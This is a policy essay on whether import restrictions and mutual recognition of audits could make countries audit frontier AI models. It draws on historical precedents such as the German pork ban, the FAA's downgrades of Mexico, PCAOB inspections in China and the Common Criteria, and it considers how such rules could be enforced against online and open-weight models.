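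The agreement didn't end the dispute. From 1892, German local authorities reinspected some of the certified pork, found trichinae in a few pieces and charged the importers for the work. The US State Department protested in 1897 that no inspection could find every infected piece. It had a good argument, because more than 30% of German trichinosis cases came from meat that German inspectors had passed.

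After some cases of fraud in the labelling of imported pork, the German parliament passed a stricter law in 1900. From 1903, its inspection procedures were so expensive and impractical that they closed the market to American meat. The US stopped its own inspections for trichinae in 1906. The import ban had led the US to create an inspection system, but it lasted only about fifteen years and ended soon after the trade did.

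It also did little for Americans, because Congress had required the inspections only for exports. As much as 100 million pounds of infected meat still reached the domestic market each year. An AI developer could similarly sell an audited model abroad while using or selling an unaudited one at home.

Meanwhile, bovine tuberculosis, which people catch from infected meat and milk, got less attention even though it killed up to several thousand people a year. Trichinosis killed about twenty a year in Germany in the 1880s. Both governments gave up systematic slaughter of cattle with tuberculosis in the early 1890s because they would have had to kill at least a fifth of their herds. A trade dispute can lead governments to spend heavily on the danger in dispute, even if it isn't the worst one.

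The United States now audits other countries' meat inspection systems to check whether they are equivalent to its own (Flynn, 2025, *Imported food requires country audits and individual inspections of foreign food facilities*). American officials use a similar approach for airlines.

### Mexico's two downgrades

Since 1992, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed how well other countries supervise airlines that fly to the United States. It judges each country's regulator, rather than individual airlines, against the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. FAA assessors look at the country's aviation law, the regulator's staff and training, how it licenses pilots and airlines, and what it does when it finds a problem.

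A country that passes is in Category 1. If the FAA moves it to Category 2, its airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones. American airlines also have to stop selling seats on those flights under their own flight numbers. This is the closest working example of jurisdictional certification. Trager and colleagues name ICAO, which writes the standards, as one of the models for their AI organisation, but it is the FAA that restricts the flights.

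The FAA moved Mexico to Category 2 in May 2021 because Mexico's aviation regulator did not meet several ICAO standards. As air travel recovered from the pandemic, American airlines could add flights between the two countries but Mexican airlines could not. Mexico worked with FAA experts on the problems and amended its aviation law in May 2023. That September, the FAA returned it to Category 1.

The downgrade gave Mexico a strong reason to act, as did the government's need for international flights at the new airport it had opened near Mexico City in 2022. But it is hard to separate the effect of the downgrade from that of the FAA's technical help. The help might have been enough on its own if Mexico mainly lacked expertise, but it would have achieved little without the downgrade if the main obstacle was a lack of political will.

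The FAA had already downgraded Mexico once, in July 2010, and restored its rating only four months later. Either the improvements didn't last, or the FAA's assessors looked more closely in 2021. A country that certified foreign AI regulators would have to keep reassessing them for the same reasons.

Flying has become much safer, and Trager and colleagues cite the fall in accidents in support of their approach. But the fall doesn't prove that restrictions on market access caused it. Over the same decades, manufacturers built more reliable engines and installed systems that warn pilots about high ground and other aircraft, and airlines improved their training. These changes would have prevented accidents even if the FAA had never downgraded any country.

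A fairer test would compare downgraded countries with similar countries that kept their rating, but fatal accidents are too rare for us to learn much from a single country. Suppose a country's airlines make 200,000 flights a year and have one fatal accident per million flights. They would average one accident every five years, and a reform that halved the risk would make it one every ten. The chance of a decade without a fatal accident would be about 14% before the reform and 37% after it, so even a decade without one would be weak evidence that the reform had worked.

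AI regulators would have the same difficulty with catastrophes. They couldn't wait for enough disasters to compare, so they would probably have to judge an audit scheme by the problems auditors found and whether developers fixed them.

### Chinese auditors and American investors

Developers' secrets are one of the main obstacles to foreign AI audits, and China long refused to let Americans inspect its audit firms for a similar reason. Companies that sell shares to the American public must have their accounts audited, and a US watchdog, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects the auditors. Its inspectors read the working papers, which record what the auditors examined and how they reached their conclusions.

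Hundreds of Chinese companies sold shares in New York, but many of their auditors were in mainland China or Hong Kong. The US demanded access to the auditors' papers for more than a decade, and Beijing resisted, citing national security, according to The Standard's *US audit inspection of Chinese companies in Hong Kong ends*.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* explains that the board must decide whether a foreign authority is preventing it from fully inspecting audit firms. If so, companies that use those firms must make extra disclosures to investors, and after three consecutive years without full inspections the US Securities and Exchange Commission must ban trading in their shares. Congress shortened this timetable in December 2022.

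The board decided in December 2021 that it could not inspect audit firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. About 200 companies risked delisting from American exchanges, according to Accounting Today's *Top PCAOB audit watchdog issues fresh warning on China inspections*. On 26 August 2022, the Chinese finance ministry and securities regulator signed an agreement with the board. The board's chair, Erica Williams, said the agreement promised access to any firm the board chose, "with no loopholes and no exceptions" (Brasseur 2022, *‘A step in the process’*).

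American inspectors worked in Hong Kong from September to November. They examined eight audits by KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm, according to Caproasia's *United States Accounting Board Secures Full Access to Inspect China Firms* (2022). The South China Morning Post reported that China had never before allowed audit records to leave the mainland for inspection. On 15 December the board withdrew its finding from the previous year, which ended the immediate threat to the companies.

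The inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four audits at KPMG's firm and three of the four at PwC's. In those seven audits, the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions on the companies' accounts, though this didn't mean the accounts were false. The board published its reports on the two firms in May 2023, and in November it fined three Chinese firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to the PCAOB's *All International Updates*.

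Of the four cases, this one gives the clearest evidence that a threat to market access worked. *Statement on PCAOB’s Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms in China* (2022) says that full compliance had taken "more than 15 years and an act of Congress". Years of requests had failed before the act, and the agreement came 20 months after it. Williams said the access "was only possible because of the leverage" the act had created, according to Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms*. She had an interest in saying so, but the timing supports her claim.

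China may have had other reasons to sign. Its economy was weak in 2022, and its government may have wanted to reassure foreign investors anyway. It also had less to hide by the time it signed. Two weeks earlier, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, had announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their departure probably put some of the most sensitive records out of the inspectors' reach, so the Americans gained access mainly to the auditors of companies that stayed. An AI developer with something to hide might also leave a market instead of letting an auditor in.

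In February 2026, the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said the audit board's new members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). In October the board's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, where he watched an inspection in Shanghai and met senior officials in Beijing. It was the first visit to China by a head of the board, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reported that the Americans would not lower their standards and that cooperation still depended on full access.

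The agreement has lasted four years, but American inspectors still depend on China's cooperation. The board must reconsider at least once a year whether it has enough access, and China knows the consequences under the act if the board decides it does not.

### The task force's lists

In the first three cases, a single government controlled access to its market. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), founded by the G7 countries in 1989, relies mostly on private banks and investors instead. It is a group of governments that writes non-binding standards against money laundering and terrorist financing.

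Assessors from other countries examine each country's laws and how well it enforces them. If they find serious gaps, the FATF can agree a plan with the government and put the country on its "grey list" until it carries out the plan. A "black list" covers the countries with the worst problems, and the FATF can ask its members to take measures against them. Most of the pressure on a grey-listed country comes from banks that demand more paperwork, charge more or turn away customers from that country.

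In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP, or about $23 billion for an economy of $300 billion. Listed countries often have other problems that deter investors, such as corruption or political instability. Kida and Paetzold controlled for many of these, but some may still affect the estimate. In a 2017 study of international bank flows, Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro found no such effect on average.

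The evidence that the lists change laws is stronger. In 2019, the political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime sooner than other countries. Governments may change their laws because they fear losing foreign money, even if the listing costs them less than they feared.

Getting off the FATF's grey list can take years. The FATF put Pakistan on the list in June 2018 and gave it 27 tasks, then added seven more in 2021. Pakistan passed new laws, stepped up prosecutions and left the list in October 2022. It had also been borrowing from the IMF since 2019, and the IMF wanted it to complete the FATF's plan. The loan may have done as much as the list to persuade the government, though without the FATF the IMF would have had no such plan to insist on.

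North Korea, by contrast, has been on the black list for more than a decade without making the changes the FATF wants. It does little business with foreign banks, so it has little to lose by staying there.

Trager and colleagues cite high compliance with the FATF's standards as further evidence for their approach. In its own 2022 review, the FATF found that 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented its recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. These ratings mostly measure whether countries have the right laws and institutions, and the FATF warned in the same review that many countries still struggled to use them effectively.

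A country can therefore improve its rating without catching more criminals. Since launderers hide what they do, nobody can reliably measure whether they now launder less money. The ratings also don't show how much of the improvement came from the lists and how much from technical help, pressure from lenders or governments' own wish to stop crime. An AI regime could have the same weakness if it certified countries for having an audit law without checking what the auditors did.

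### Why trade treaties did better than others

These four cases are well known partly because the pressure worked, so they may give too favourable a picture. For a much broader review, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues searched 24,096 records for studies that measured the effects of treaties between more than two countries. They found 224 and combined the results of the 82 better ones.

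Treaties on trade and finance usually achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall, and a few may have done harm. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, say that studies of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child found the most harmful effects, including more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for breaking them.

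Outside trade and finance, the only design feature studied that was associated with better results was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This is also discouraging for the Paris Call, which has no penalties.

The review also found signs that treaties achieve less when more countries negotiate them. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiators weaken the text to accommodate everyone. This supports Trager and colleagues' idea of starting an AI agreement with a small group.

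The success of trade treaties is weaker support for AI trade conditions than it may seem. Trade treaties are usually meant to increase trade, which exporters in every member country want anyway. If a treaty restricted trade to make governments audit their AI companies, many of those companies might resist the audits. The finding on enforcement is more relevant, but governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to obey, in which case they would comply because of that intention rather than the penalties.

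Another limitation is that the review is better evidence on which types of treaty worked than on how much good they did. To combine studies that measured very different things, Hoffman and colleagues converted the results into Z-statistics. A Z-statistic shows how clearly an effect differs from zero, but it also grows with sample size, so a small effect in a large study can score as high as a large effect in a small one.

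It also doesn't directly test the methods used in the four cases, which relied mostly on national laws and non-binding standards. The German ban, the American flight restrictions and the threat to Chinese companies didn't need a treaty to take effect.

### What the successful cases have in common

The country that gave in stood to lose something it could not easily replace. Chinese companies had no full substitute for American investors, and Mexican airlines could not replace their US routes. But American meat packers had a large home market and other customers abroad, which may be one reason the German ban took so much longer to work.

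The losses also fell on businesses that could put pressure on their own government. Mexican airlines wanted their regulator to improve because its failings had stopped them from growing. A frontier developer that could not sell abroad until its country had an audit law might lobby its government for one. But it might also ask its government to retaliate, as many American newspapers urged during the pork dispute.

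In all four cases, the government under pressure could find out fairly precisely what it had to do. Germany wanted someone to examine pork under a microscope, and the American audit board wanted to see working papers. Both governments could tell when the demand had been met, so the restriction or threat could end. A demand that AI models be "safe" would be much harder to satisfy, because there is no agreed test for safety. Governments could more easily start by demanding that a qualified outside auditor get enough access to test the model, and a breach would be easy to recognise.

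This would not guarantee good audits. The American inspectors had full access in Hong Kong and found that most of the audits they examined were deficient. But they could learn this only because they had access, and inspectors would also need access to find deficiencies in AI audits.

A threat also worked better when the government making it had little room to back down. Under the American act of 2020, the SEC must ban trading once the conditions are met. Chinese officials couldn't count on a friendly president to ignore the problem, although Congress could have changed the law. This supports Trager and colleagues' proposal to write AI import bans into national law, but their proposal would need dozens of legislatures to act, while the American act needed only Congress.

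Importing countries had to keep up the pressure after their first success. Mexico failed its assessment again eleven years after the first downgrade, and the United States dropped its inspections for trichinae once Germany had closed its market. An importing country that stopped checking after the first good AI audit could expect a similar lapse.

Finally, governments tended to get only what they asked for. Germany asked for inspection of exported pork, so the pork that Americans ate went uninspected. The FAA asked Mexico for a better regulator, and that regulator also supervises domestic flights. If importing countries want audits to cover models that developers use only internally, they will probably have to assess the developers' regulators as well as the models they import.

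## Has mutual recognition worked for technical products?

Regulators now accept one another's checks on radio equipment, drug factories and medical device makers. This took years, and some agreements never came into use. Recognition worked best when both sides already applied much the same rules and each regulator could still make its own final decision.

### The EU-US agreement of 1998

The EU and the United States spent four years negotiating the first major agreement of this kind, the *Agreement on Mutual Recognition between the European Community and the United States* (1998). It has a general framework and an annex for each of six sectors. In most sectors, laboratories on each side were meant to check products against the other side's rules, as in the second step of the kettle example, and neither side would change its own rules. For drug factories, each side would accept the other's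 inspection reports.

The table shows what happened to each annex. It draws on *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016) and on later announcements about drug factories.

| Annex | Came into use | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | December 2000 | Still working in 2016 |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with one another) | December 2000 | Still working in 2016, though the EU no longer required outside checks |
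| Recreational boats | June 2000 | Out of use since 2006, after the EU added rules on noise and emissions |
| Electrical safety | Never | The US regulator rejected European applications |
| Medical devices | Never | Both sides gave up in 2003 |
| Drug factories | November 2017 | The US had recognised every EU country by July 2019 |

By 2003, the working annexes covered only about a fifth of the trade in the five sectors other than boats.

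The electrical annex failed because the US regulator responsible for carrying it out didn't trust European checks. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) decides which laboratories may certify electrical equipment for American workplaces. Under the annex, it was supposed to rely on European authorities to inspect laboratories in Europe. But the EU forwarded applications from 15 countries without much review, and many of the applications were not in English. OSHA insisted on making its own visits, began charging for its work and rejected several applications. The European Commission thought this broke the agreement. American electrical manufacturers didn't mind, since OSHA's rules protected them from foreign competitors.

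The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which was responsible for drugs and medical devices, had similar doubts. It had three years to decide whether European drug inspections were equivalent to its own. It wanted to study each country's laws and practices and have European officials join its training and inspections, but complained that it had no extra money for this. One FDA official said the agency had "refused to compromise its mission of protecting health for balance of trade purposes".

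Canada assessed the same 15 European systems in less time than the FDA had, so the task was possible. Canada may have set an easier test, but the comparison suggests that money and willingness mattered at least as much as the difficulty of the work.

The trade negotiators had made promises that OSHA and the FDA would have to carry out. In 2004, Commission staff concluded that a political agreement can't guarantee results when an independent agency has to implement it, and they advised against more such agreements with the United States. The same problem could arise with AI. If an American president promised to accept European audits, Illinois might still require its own annual audit unless Congress overrode the state's law.

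The EU and the United States signed another agreement in 2004, covering 49 types of marine equipment. It was fairly easy to conclude because both sides already followed the rules of the International Maritime Organization, a UN agency. A product that met one side's requirements could be sold in the other's market without more tests.

### Twenty-one years to accept a factory inspection

The drug annex eventually recovered. The European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) explains that the two sides amended the annex in 2017 after pilot projects on inspections. The EU recognised the FDA in June of that year. The FDA then approved the EU's national inspectorates in stages, starting with a small group in November. It recognised Germany's in June 2019 and the last, Slovakia's, two weeks later. Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement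 on pharmaceutical inspections finalised* reports that the FDA needed five years for these assessments.

Once the FDA had finished its assessments, European importers could stop retesting each batch of American medicine if the manufacturer had tested it in the United States. The two sides extended the arrangement to veterinary medicines in 2023, and the FDA completed the veterinary assessments in May 2026.

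The pilot projects probably helped because they let inspectors see how their counterparts worked. The FDA also had more to gain than in 1998, because much of the world's drug production had moved to India and China. Every inspection the FDA could skip in Europe left it more time to inspect factories in those countries.

The FDA recognizes some European inspectorates for fewer products than others. FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement* lists the exceptions. Malta's recognition doesn't cover sterile medicines, for example, and Slovakia's covers only certain ingredients for medicines taken by mouth. The arrangement still excludes human vaccines, and either side may inspect a factory on the other's territory in exceptional cases. A government could limit its recognition of AI audits in the same way, by accepting another country's cyber tests but running its own tests of whether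 a model can help someone make biological weapons.

Since October 2025, European authorities have also been able to rely on FDA inspections in other parts of the world on a case-by-case basis.

### One audit for five regulators

The medical-device annex never came into use, but the FDA later joined another scheme that did, the Medical Device Single Audit Program. An international forum of regulators set up a group in 2012 to develop the program, whose members are the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. According to FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)*, one audit by a recognised organisation covers the relevant requirements of all five regulators.

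The auditor checks how a manufacturer designs its products, chooses suppliers and handles complaints against a common international standard and the requirements of each member country where the company sells. Each regulator then decides what to do with the report. The FDA can use it in place of a routine inspection, while Canada requires a certificate from the programme before it will license most types of device. The audit doesn't approve any device, so a company still needs each country's permission to sell a new pacemaker there.

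This is closer to an audit of an AI developer's safety controls than to an audit of a model. It also avoids the main problem of 1998. The regulators assess the auditing organisations themselves, so the FDA doesn't have to rely on auditors that another government has chosen.

Few manufacturers joined at first. The programme began with a three-year voluntary pilot, which aimed to recruit 330 companies by the end of 2016. Halfway through, the pilot had recruited 45, according to Medtech Insight's *FDA Report*. Medtech Insight's *More Manufacturers Sign Up For Single Audits As MDSAP Becomes Operational* reported a "rapid increase" in enquiries after the pilot ended.

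Canada probably made the biggest difference. During the pilot, it announced that it would replace its own audit scheme with the international one, and it did so in 2019. Emergo by UL's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* notes that Canada is the only country where manufacturers must take part. Canada is a much smaller market than the United States, but a manufacturer that needed the audit for Canada could also use it elsewhere.

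A mid-sized country could do the same for AI if several others accepted the same audit in place of their own.

Auditors carried out 31,426 audits in 82 countries under the programme between January 2018 and May 2025, according to IMDRF (2026), the forum that created it. By then, 7,357 sites were taking part, about 4% more than in 2024. In a 2024 Japanese survey, 67.5% of respondents said that the audit had brought a cost benefit. The survey result is encouraging, but companies that found the audit too expensive may never have joined.

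The UK and South Korea have expressed interest in full membership of the programme, according to MedTech Europe's *Call to manufacturers* (2026), and several regulators are exploring ways to combine the audit with checks against their own rules.

### The Common Criteria for software

Software is a harder case because it changes often. The closest precedent for AI audits is the Common Criteria, a set of rules for testing the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. Governments use it mainly when they buy these products. Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), which dates from 1998, accept certain certificates from other members.

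An evaluation has four main steps:

1. The vendor states which threats the product should resist. It can write its own list or use a "protection profile", which sets out security requirements for a type of product.
2. The vendor specifies the exact version and settings that the laboratory will test.
3. A laboratory examines the product. The depth of the examination depends on the "evaluation assurance level" (EAL), which runs from 1 to 7.
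4. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and decides whether to issue a certificate.

A higher level means the laboratory checked the vendor's claims more thoroughly, which doesn't necessarily make the product more secure. A firewall could be certified at level 4 for a short list of easy claims. GovLoop's *Common Criteria* says that vendors advertise the level but rarely explain what the laboratory tested. A buyer of an AI model could have the same difficulty with a certificate that said "thoroughly tested" without specifying for what.

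An evaluation at the middle levels can take a year or more and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, though both figures vary a lot with the product and with how much documentation the vendor already has.

The arrangement originally covered certificates up to level 4, but in 2012 its members agreed to narrow it. CCRA's *Vision Statement* called for "comparable, reproducible and cost-effective evaluation results" and for tests that didn't seriously raise prices or delay products. When every vendor wrote its own list of claims, a buyer could hardly compare two certificates, even at the same level. The members therefore wanted technical experts to write common profiles specifying what every laboratory should test and how.

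The new arrangement took effect in September 2014. Under it, members recognise certificates that follow one of the common profiles, according to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*. They recognise other certificates only up to level 2, plus a check on how the vendor fixes flaws. All the members had supported common profiles, but two objected to the limit, according to CCRA.

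The limit excludes a lot of evaluation work. Most commercial products have certificates between level 2 and an extended version of level 4, according to the testing firm QIMA's *Common Criteria in 2026*. Laboratories have to read a product's source code only at level 4 and above. Outside the common profiles, governments therefore recognise one another's shallower checks but not the deeper ones, which depend more on a laboratory's skill and judgement. A smaller group of European countries kept recognising higher levels among themselves for products such as smart cards, with which their laboratories had a lot of shared experience.

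AI audits may divide in the same way. Governments could agree fairly easily to accept a standard set of hacking challenges. They would probably be slower to accept a foreign team's judgement that a model with its safeguards off couldn't help make a pathogen, although that judgement may matter more.

A country doesn't need its own laboratories to join the arrangement. Cyprus joined in August 2025 as a "certificate consuming" member, meaning it accepts certificates but doesn't issue them (CCRA's *News and Events*). Countries that buy frontier AI but can't test it could join an AI agreement on similar terms.

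### What a patch does to a certificate

A Common Criteria certificate applies to one version of a product. If the vendor fixes a security flaw a week after certification, the certificate doesn't automatically cover the fixed version.

Suppose an evaluation takes nine months and the vendor releases a patch every month. By the time the certificate arrives, the certified version is nine patches out of date. A government office that may use only certified software must then run a version with known flaws, while an office without that restriction can use a safer, uncertified one. *Common Criteria Evaluation*, a piece of software documentation, mentions this criticism and presents the common profiles as a response, since they make the tests easier to repeat.

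The scheme has two other ways to deal with patches. For a minor change, the vendor can explain the likely effect on security to the certification body, which may extend the certificate without a new evaluation. A major change needs at least a partial re-evaluation. But a change's effect on security can't be judged by its size, because altering one line of code can disable a password check.

The vendor can also have the laboratory examine how it receives reports of flaws, corrects them and sends out patches. This is the extra check that the 2014 arrangement recognises. It gives buyers some confidence in later versions, but nobody outside the company has tested those versions.

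AI audits go out of date in the same way, and developers release new models so often that a slowly issued certificate is of little use. An AI agreement would need to specify which changes invalidate a certificate, preferably by requiring a short set of tests after every update. If the results changed by more than an agreed amount, the auditor would have to reassess the model. The developer could run these tests itself, provided the auditor sometimes repeated them without warning.

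### Singapore's labels for smart devices

Singapore has found a quicker way to recognise checks on simpler products. Its Cyber Security Agency awards labels at four levels to devices such as cameras and smart lights. The lowest level requires basic precautions, such as not giving every device the same password, and the highest requires a laboratory to try to break into the device. By October 2025, the agency had awarded more than 800 labels (Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Signs MOU with the United Kingdom on Cooperation on Mutual Recognition*).

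Singapore has mutual recognition arrangements for cybersecurity labels on consumer IoT devices with Finland, Germany, South Korea, the UK and Japan. The arrangement with Japan took effect on 1 June 2026 (Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, *Singapore Signs Memorandum of Cooperation with Japan on Mutual Recognition*). The countries didn't have to adopt identical labels. Germany accepts Singapore's labels from level 2 upwards, and Singapore treats the German label as equal to its own level 2 (Digital Watch, *Singapore and Germany signed mutual recognition arrangement on cybersecurity consumer IoT labels*). A British device that complies with UK law gets only a simpler application process for Singapore's level 1.

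These arrangements were easier to reach than an AI agreement would be, since most of the labels are voluntary and a mistake in labelling a smart light is unlikely to cause a disaster. They also depend on both countries keeping their schemes. Finland closed its own, so mutual recognition with Singapore ended on 1 August 2025 (Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT*).

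Still, matching levels is a useful idea for AI. A Japanese regulator could treat a British test with ordinary customer access as level 1 and one with the safeguards off as level 3. It could then accept each test at its level without asking Britain to change either.

### How Europe relied on American approval of the 737 MAX

Aircraft regulators rely on one another more than most regulators do, and the Boeing 737 MAX showed how this can fail. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, gives its own approval to American aircraft but relies on much of the work already done by its American counterpart, the FAA. Under an agreement in force since May 2011, EASA became less and less involved in reviewing designs that the FAA had approved, according to AIN (2021), an aviation news service.

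EASA was relying on the FAA's checks of the 737 MAX, and the FAA had left many of them to Boeing employees.

Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. A US congressional committee later found "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (Travel Weekly's *Boeing 737 Max failings mean safety process will never be same*).

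EASA had kept the power to ground the Boeing 737 Max in Europe, and it did so a day before the FAA grounded the aircraft in the United States. It then ran its own review, with its own flight tests and simulator sessions. It cleared the aircraft in January 2021, about ten weeks after the FAA, as AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) reported.

Patrick Ky, then EASA's director, told the European Parliament that the agency had stopped reducing its involvement in American projects and begun increasing it. After one bad American approval, EASA would also look more closely at aircraft from Canada and Brazil, according to Air Freight News.

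The agreement survived, and trust recovered. Ky's successor, Florian Guillermet, told Hepher and Plucinska of Reuters that relations had "improved quite a lot" and that the two agencies were working as "trustful partners".

An independent review on this scale takes a lot of staff. EASA used a team of 20 for almost 20 months, according to Airport Technology, which is about 400 person-months if they all worked on it full time. The 36 people in the European Commission's AI evaluation unit would need about 11 months for a similar review, working on nothing else. Regulators that don't have the staff to repeat every foreign audit could still repeat a few, especially those of a country's most important companies.

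### What the agreements did for trade

Economists often estimate the effect of such agreements with a "gravity model". The model predicts how much two countries trade based on the size of their economies, the distance between them and other features, such as a common language. If countries with an agreement trade more than the model predicts, the agreement may be the reason. But countries tend to sign agreements with partners they already expect to trade with more.

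According to Correia de Brito and colleagues, a 2012 study by Orefice, Piermartini and Rocha found that trade was about 7% higher when a trade agreement dealt with technical barriers. That figure includes the effect of common standards as well as mutual recognition.

*Your assessment is welcome here* studied a single arrangement, which Mexico made with Canada and the United States for electronics, and estimated that exports of the products covered rose by around 23%. The estimate may not apply to other industries, because electronics companies often send parts across the same border several times.

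Some agreements had no measurable effect. A study of the EU's agreement with Australia found none, but it looked at only the first two or three years, and the EU and Australia traded little in the sectors the agreement covered.

*Regionalism in Standards* (Chen and Mattoo, 2004) found that mutual recognition agreements generally increased trade unless they had restrictive rules of origin, which limit the benefit to goods made in the member countries. A similar rule would make many AI agreements nearly useless. If Japan and Canada recognised each other's audits only for models developed in one of the two countries, the agreement would exclude nearly every frontier model.

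Recognition also removes only part of the cost of selling abroad. Regulatory differences and other technical barriers added an estimated 19% to 23% to the cost of transatlantic trade in telecoms equipment, even though the 1998 agreement's telecoms annex was working. Correia de Brito and colleagues think that repeated testing usually accounts for at most a few percentage points of such costs. An AI developer would similarly save money on audits but might still have to build different safeguards for different countries.

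These studies measure trade, so they can't show whether the products were safe. Exports would also rise if every country accepted worthless certificates.

### What AI audits would need first

The easiest agreements to carry out relied on rules that both sides already shared. For AI, a few governments could start with a common test on one subject, such as whether a model can break into a computer network. They would have to agree on how to grade it and on the test conditions that greatly affected results in the international network's joint tests. More sensitive tests could follow once different laboratories got similar results on the simpler ones.

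The regulators would need to check the auditors together before their governments promised to recognise each other's audits. For example, a British official could watch an audit in Paris, and a French official could repeat part of one in London. These checks would need funding, and the agencies that will rely on the audits should help write the agreement. If those agencies are unwilling to carry it out, it may not work in practice, as happened with OSHA and the FDA.

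At least one government would have to require the audit, as Canada did for medical devices. Illinois already does, but other governments could not accept its audits without knowing how the auditors tested the models and what they found.

Each government should begin by recognising the evidence but still decide for itself whether to allow the model. It would also need the right to ask for test records, repeat an audit and stop sales in an emergency. EASA had to use similar powers against an aircraft that both regulators had approved.

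## Can a market-access condition be enforced on software?

An uncertified AI model is much easier to hide than a grounded aircraft. When the EU grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, its regulators would easily have noticed an airline that kept flying it. But people can use an AI model over the internet while it runs on a computer abroad, and if the developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them.

Suppose Canada bars uncertified frontier models, and a foreign developer offers one both as a paid online service and as a free download. Canadians could pay for the service, download the weights and run them, buy a product that contains the model, or buy work that somebody abroad did with its help.

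### Paying for the online service

Canada could fine the developer if it had an office or other assets there. If not, the government could order card companies to refuse payments to it, app stores to remove its app and internet providers to block its website. It could also require companies that resell access to many developers' models to check for a certificate first.

Most of these companies would know little about which model the customer was using. A card company knows only the merchant's name and the amount. An app store knows who published an app, but the app may send its users' questions to any model on any server.

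In 2006, the United States passed a law requiring banks and card networks to block payments to illegal gambling websites. In 2011, prosecutors charged the founders of three large poker sites with disguising gamblers' payments as purchases of goods such as jewellery and golf balls. By then, the sites had kept their American customers for more than four years despite the law.

Users can also get round a block themselves, with a foreign payment card or a connection that hides their location. China hasn't approved any American model, and American developers officially exclude Chinese users. Yet *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that the models are popular among Chinese researchers, who reach them through computers in other countries. MacCarthy adds that the Chinese authorities have implicitly tolerated this, so the researchers' access doesn't show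 how well a determined government could enforce a block.

A rule that some customers evade could still persuade a developer to get certified. Suppose a developer has 100 Canadian customers, and ten large companies provide 70% of its Canadian revenue. Those ten obey the rule because their lawyers would notice a breach. The other 90 each pay about the same amount, and half of them evade the rule. Without certification, the developer would keep those 45 customers but lose 85% of its Canadian revenue. The rule does much less to protect the public, since anyone planning a crime is likely to be among the 45.

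### Running the weights at home or in the cloud

For open models, MacCarthy would make distributors responsible. Cloud providers and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share code and models, would have to make sure that a foreign open model had passed American safety tests before they hosted it.

A site could recognise an exact copy of a model by its hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash already uses hashes to check model files. But changing a single number in the file changes the hash, so anyone who retrains the model slightly, or compresses it to fit a smaller computer, produces a file whose hash no longer matches the original's. The site could look for similarities between the weights instead, though this takes more work, and users could still download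 the file from a site abroad.

Small models run on a laptop, but the largest need equipment that few people own. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. A user would need seven data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load it. Many companies would rent the chips, so the cloud provider is probably the best place to enforce the rule. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly argues that export controls can still work after a model is published if they target the right chokepoints.

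A cloud provider knows who its customers are and how many chips they rent, but it can't normally see which models they run. A US rule of November 2026 requires data centres abroad that serve companies in countries such as China to identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). Canada could go further and require business customers to declare which models they run, with penalties for false declarations. A customer could avoid this by renting chips in another country.

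Blocking downloads may also give a developer who earns nothing from free copies little reason to seek a certificate. But a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China (2026) found that new licences for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A developer that charges these users has some revenue to lose.

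### A model inside another company's product

Airbnb's customer-service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Their customers may not know that a Chinese model is involved.

Canada could hold a product's seller or importer responsible, as it would for a dangerous battery inside a toy. The seller would have to ask its suppliers which models they used. The House report recommends an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

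Such a list is only as reliable as the suppliers. A company can adapt a model, rename it and sell it to another company that adapts it again. If the seller depends on three suppliers in a row, and each has a 90% chance of giving a correct answer, the chance that all three do is 73%. The seller could also check the finished product's answers for signs of the original model, but further training can remove those signs.

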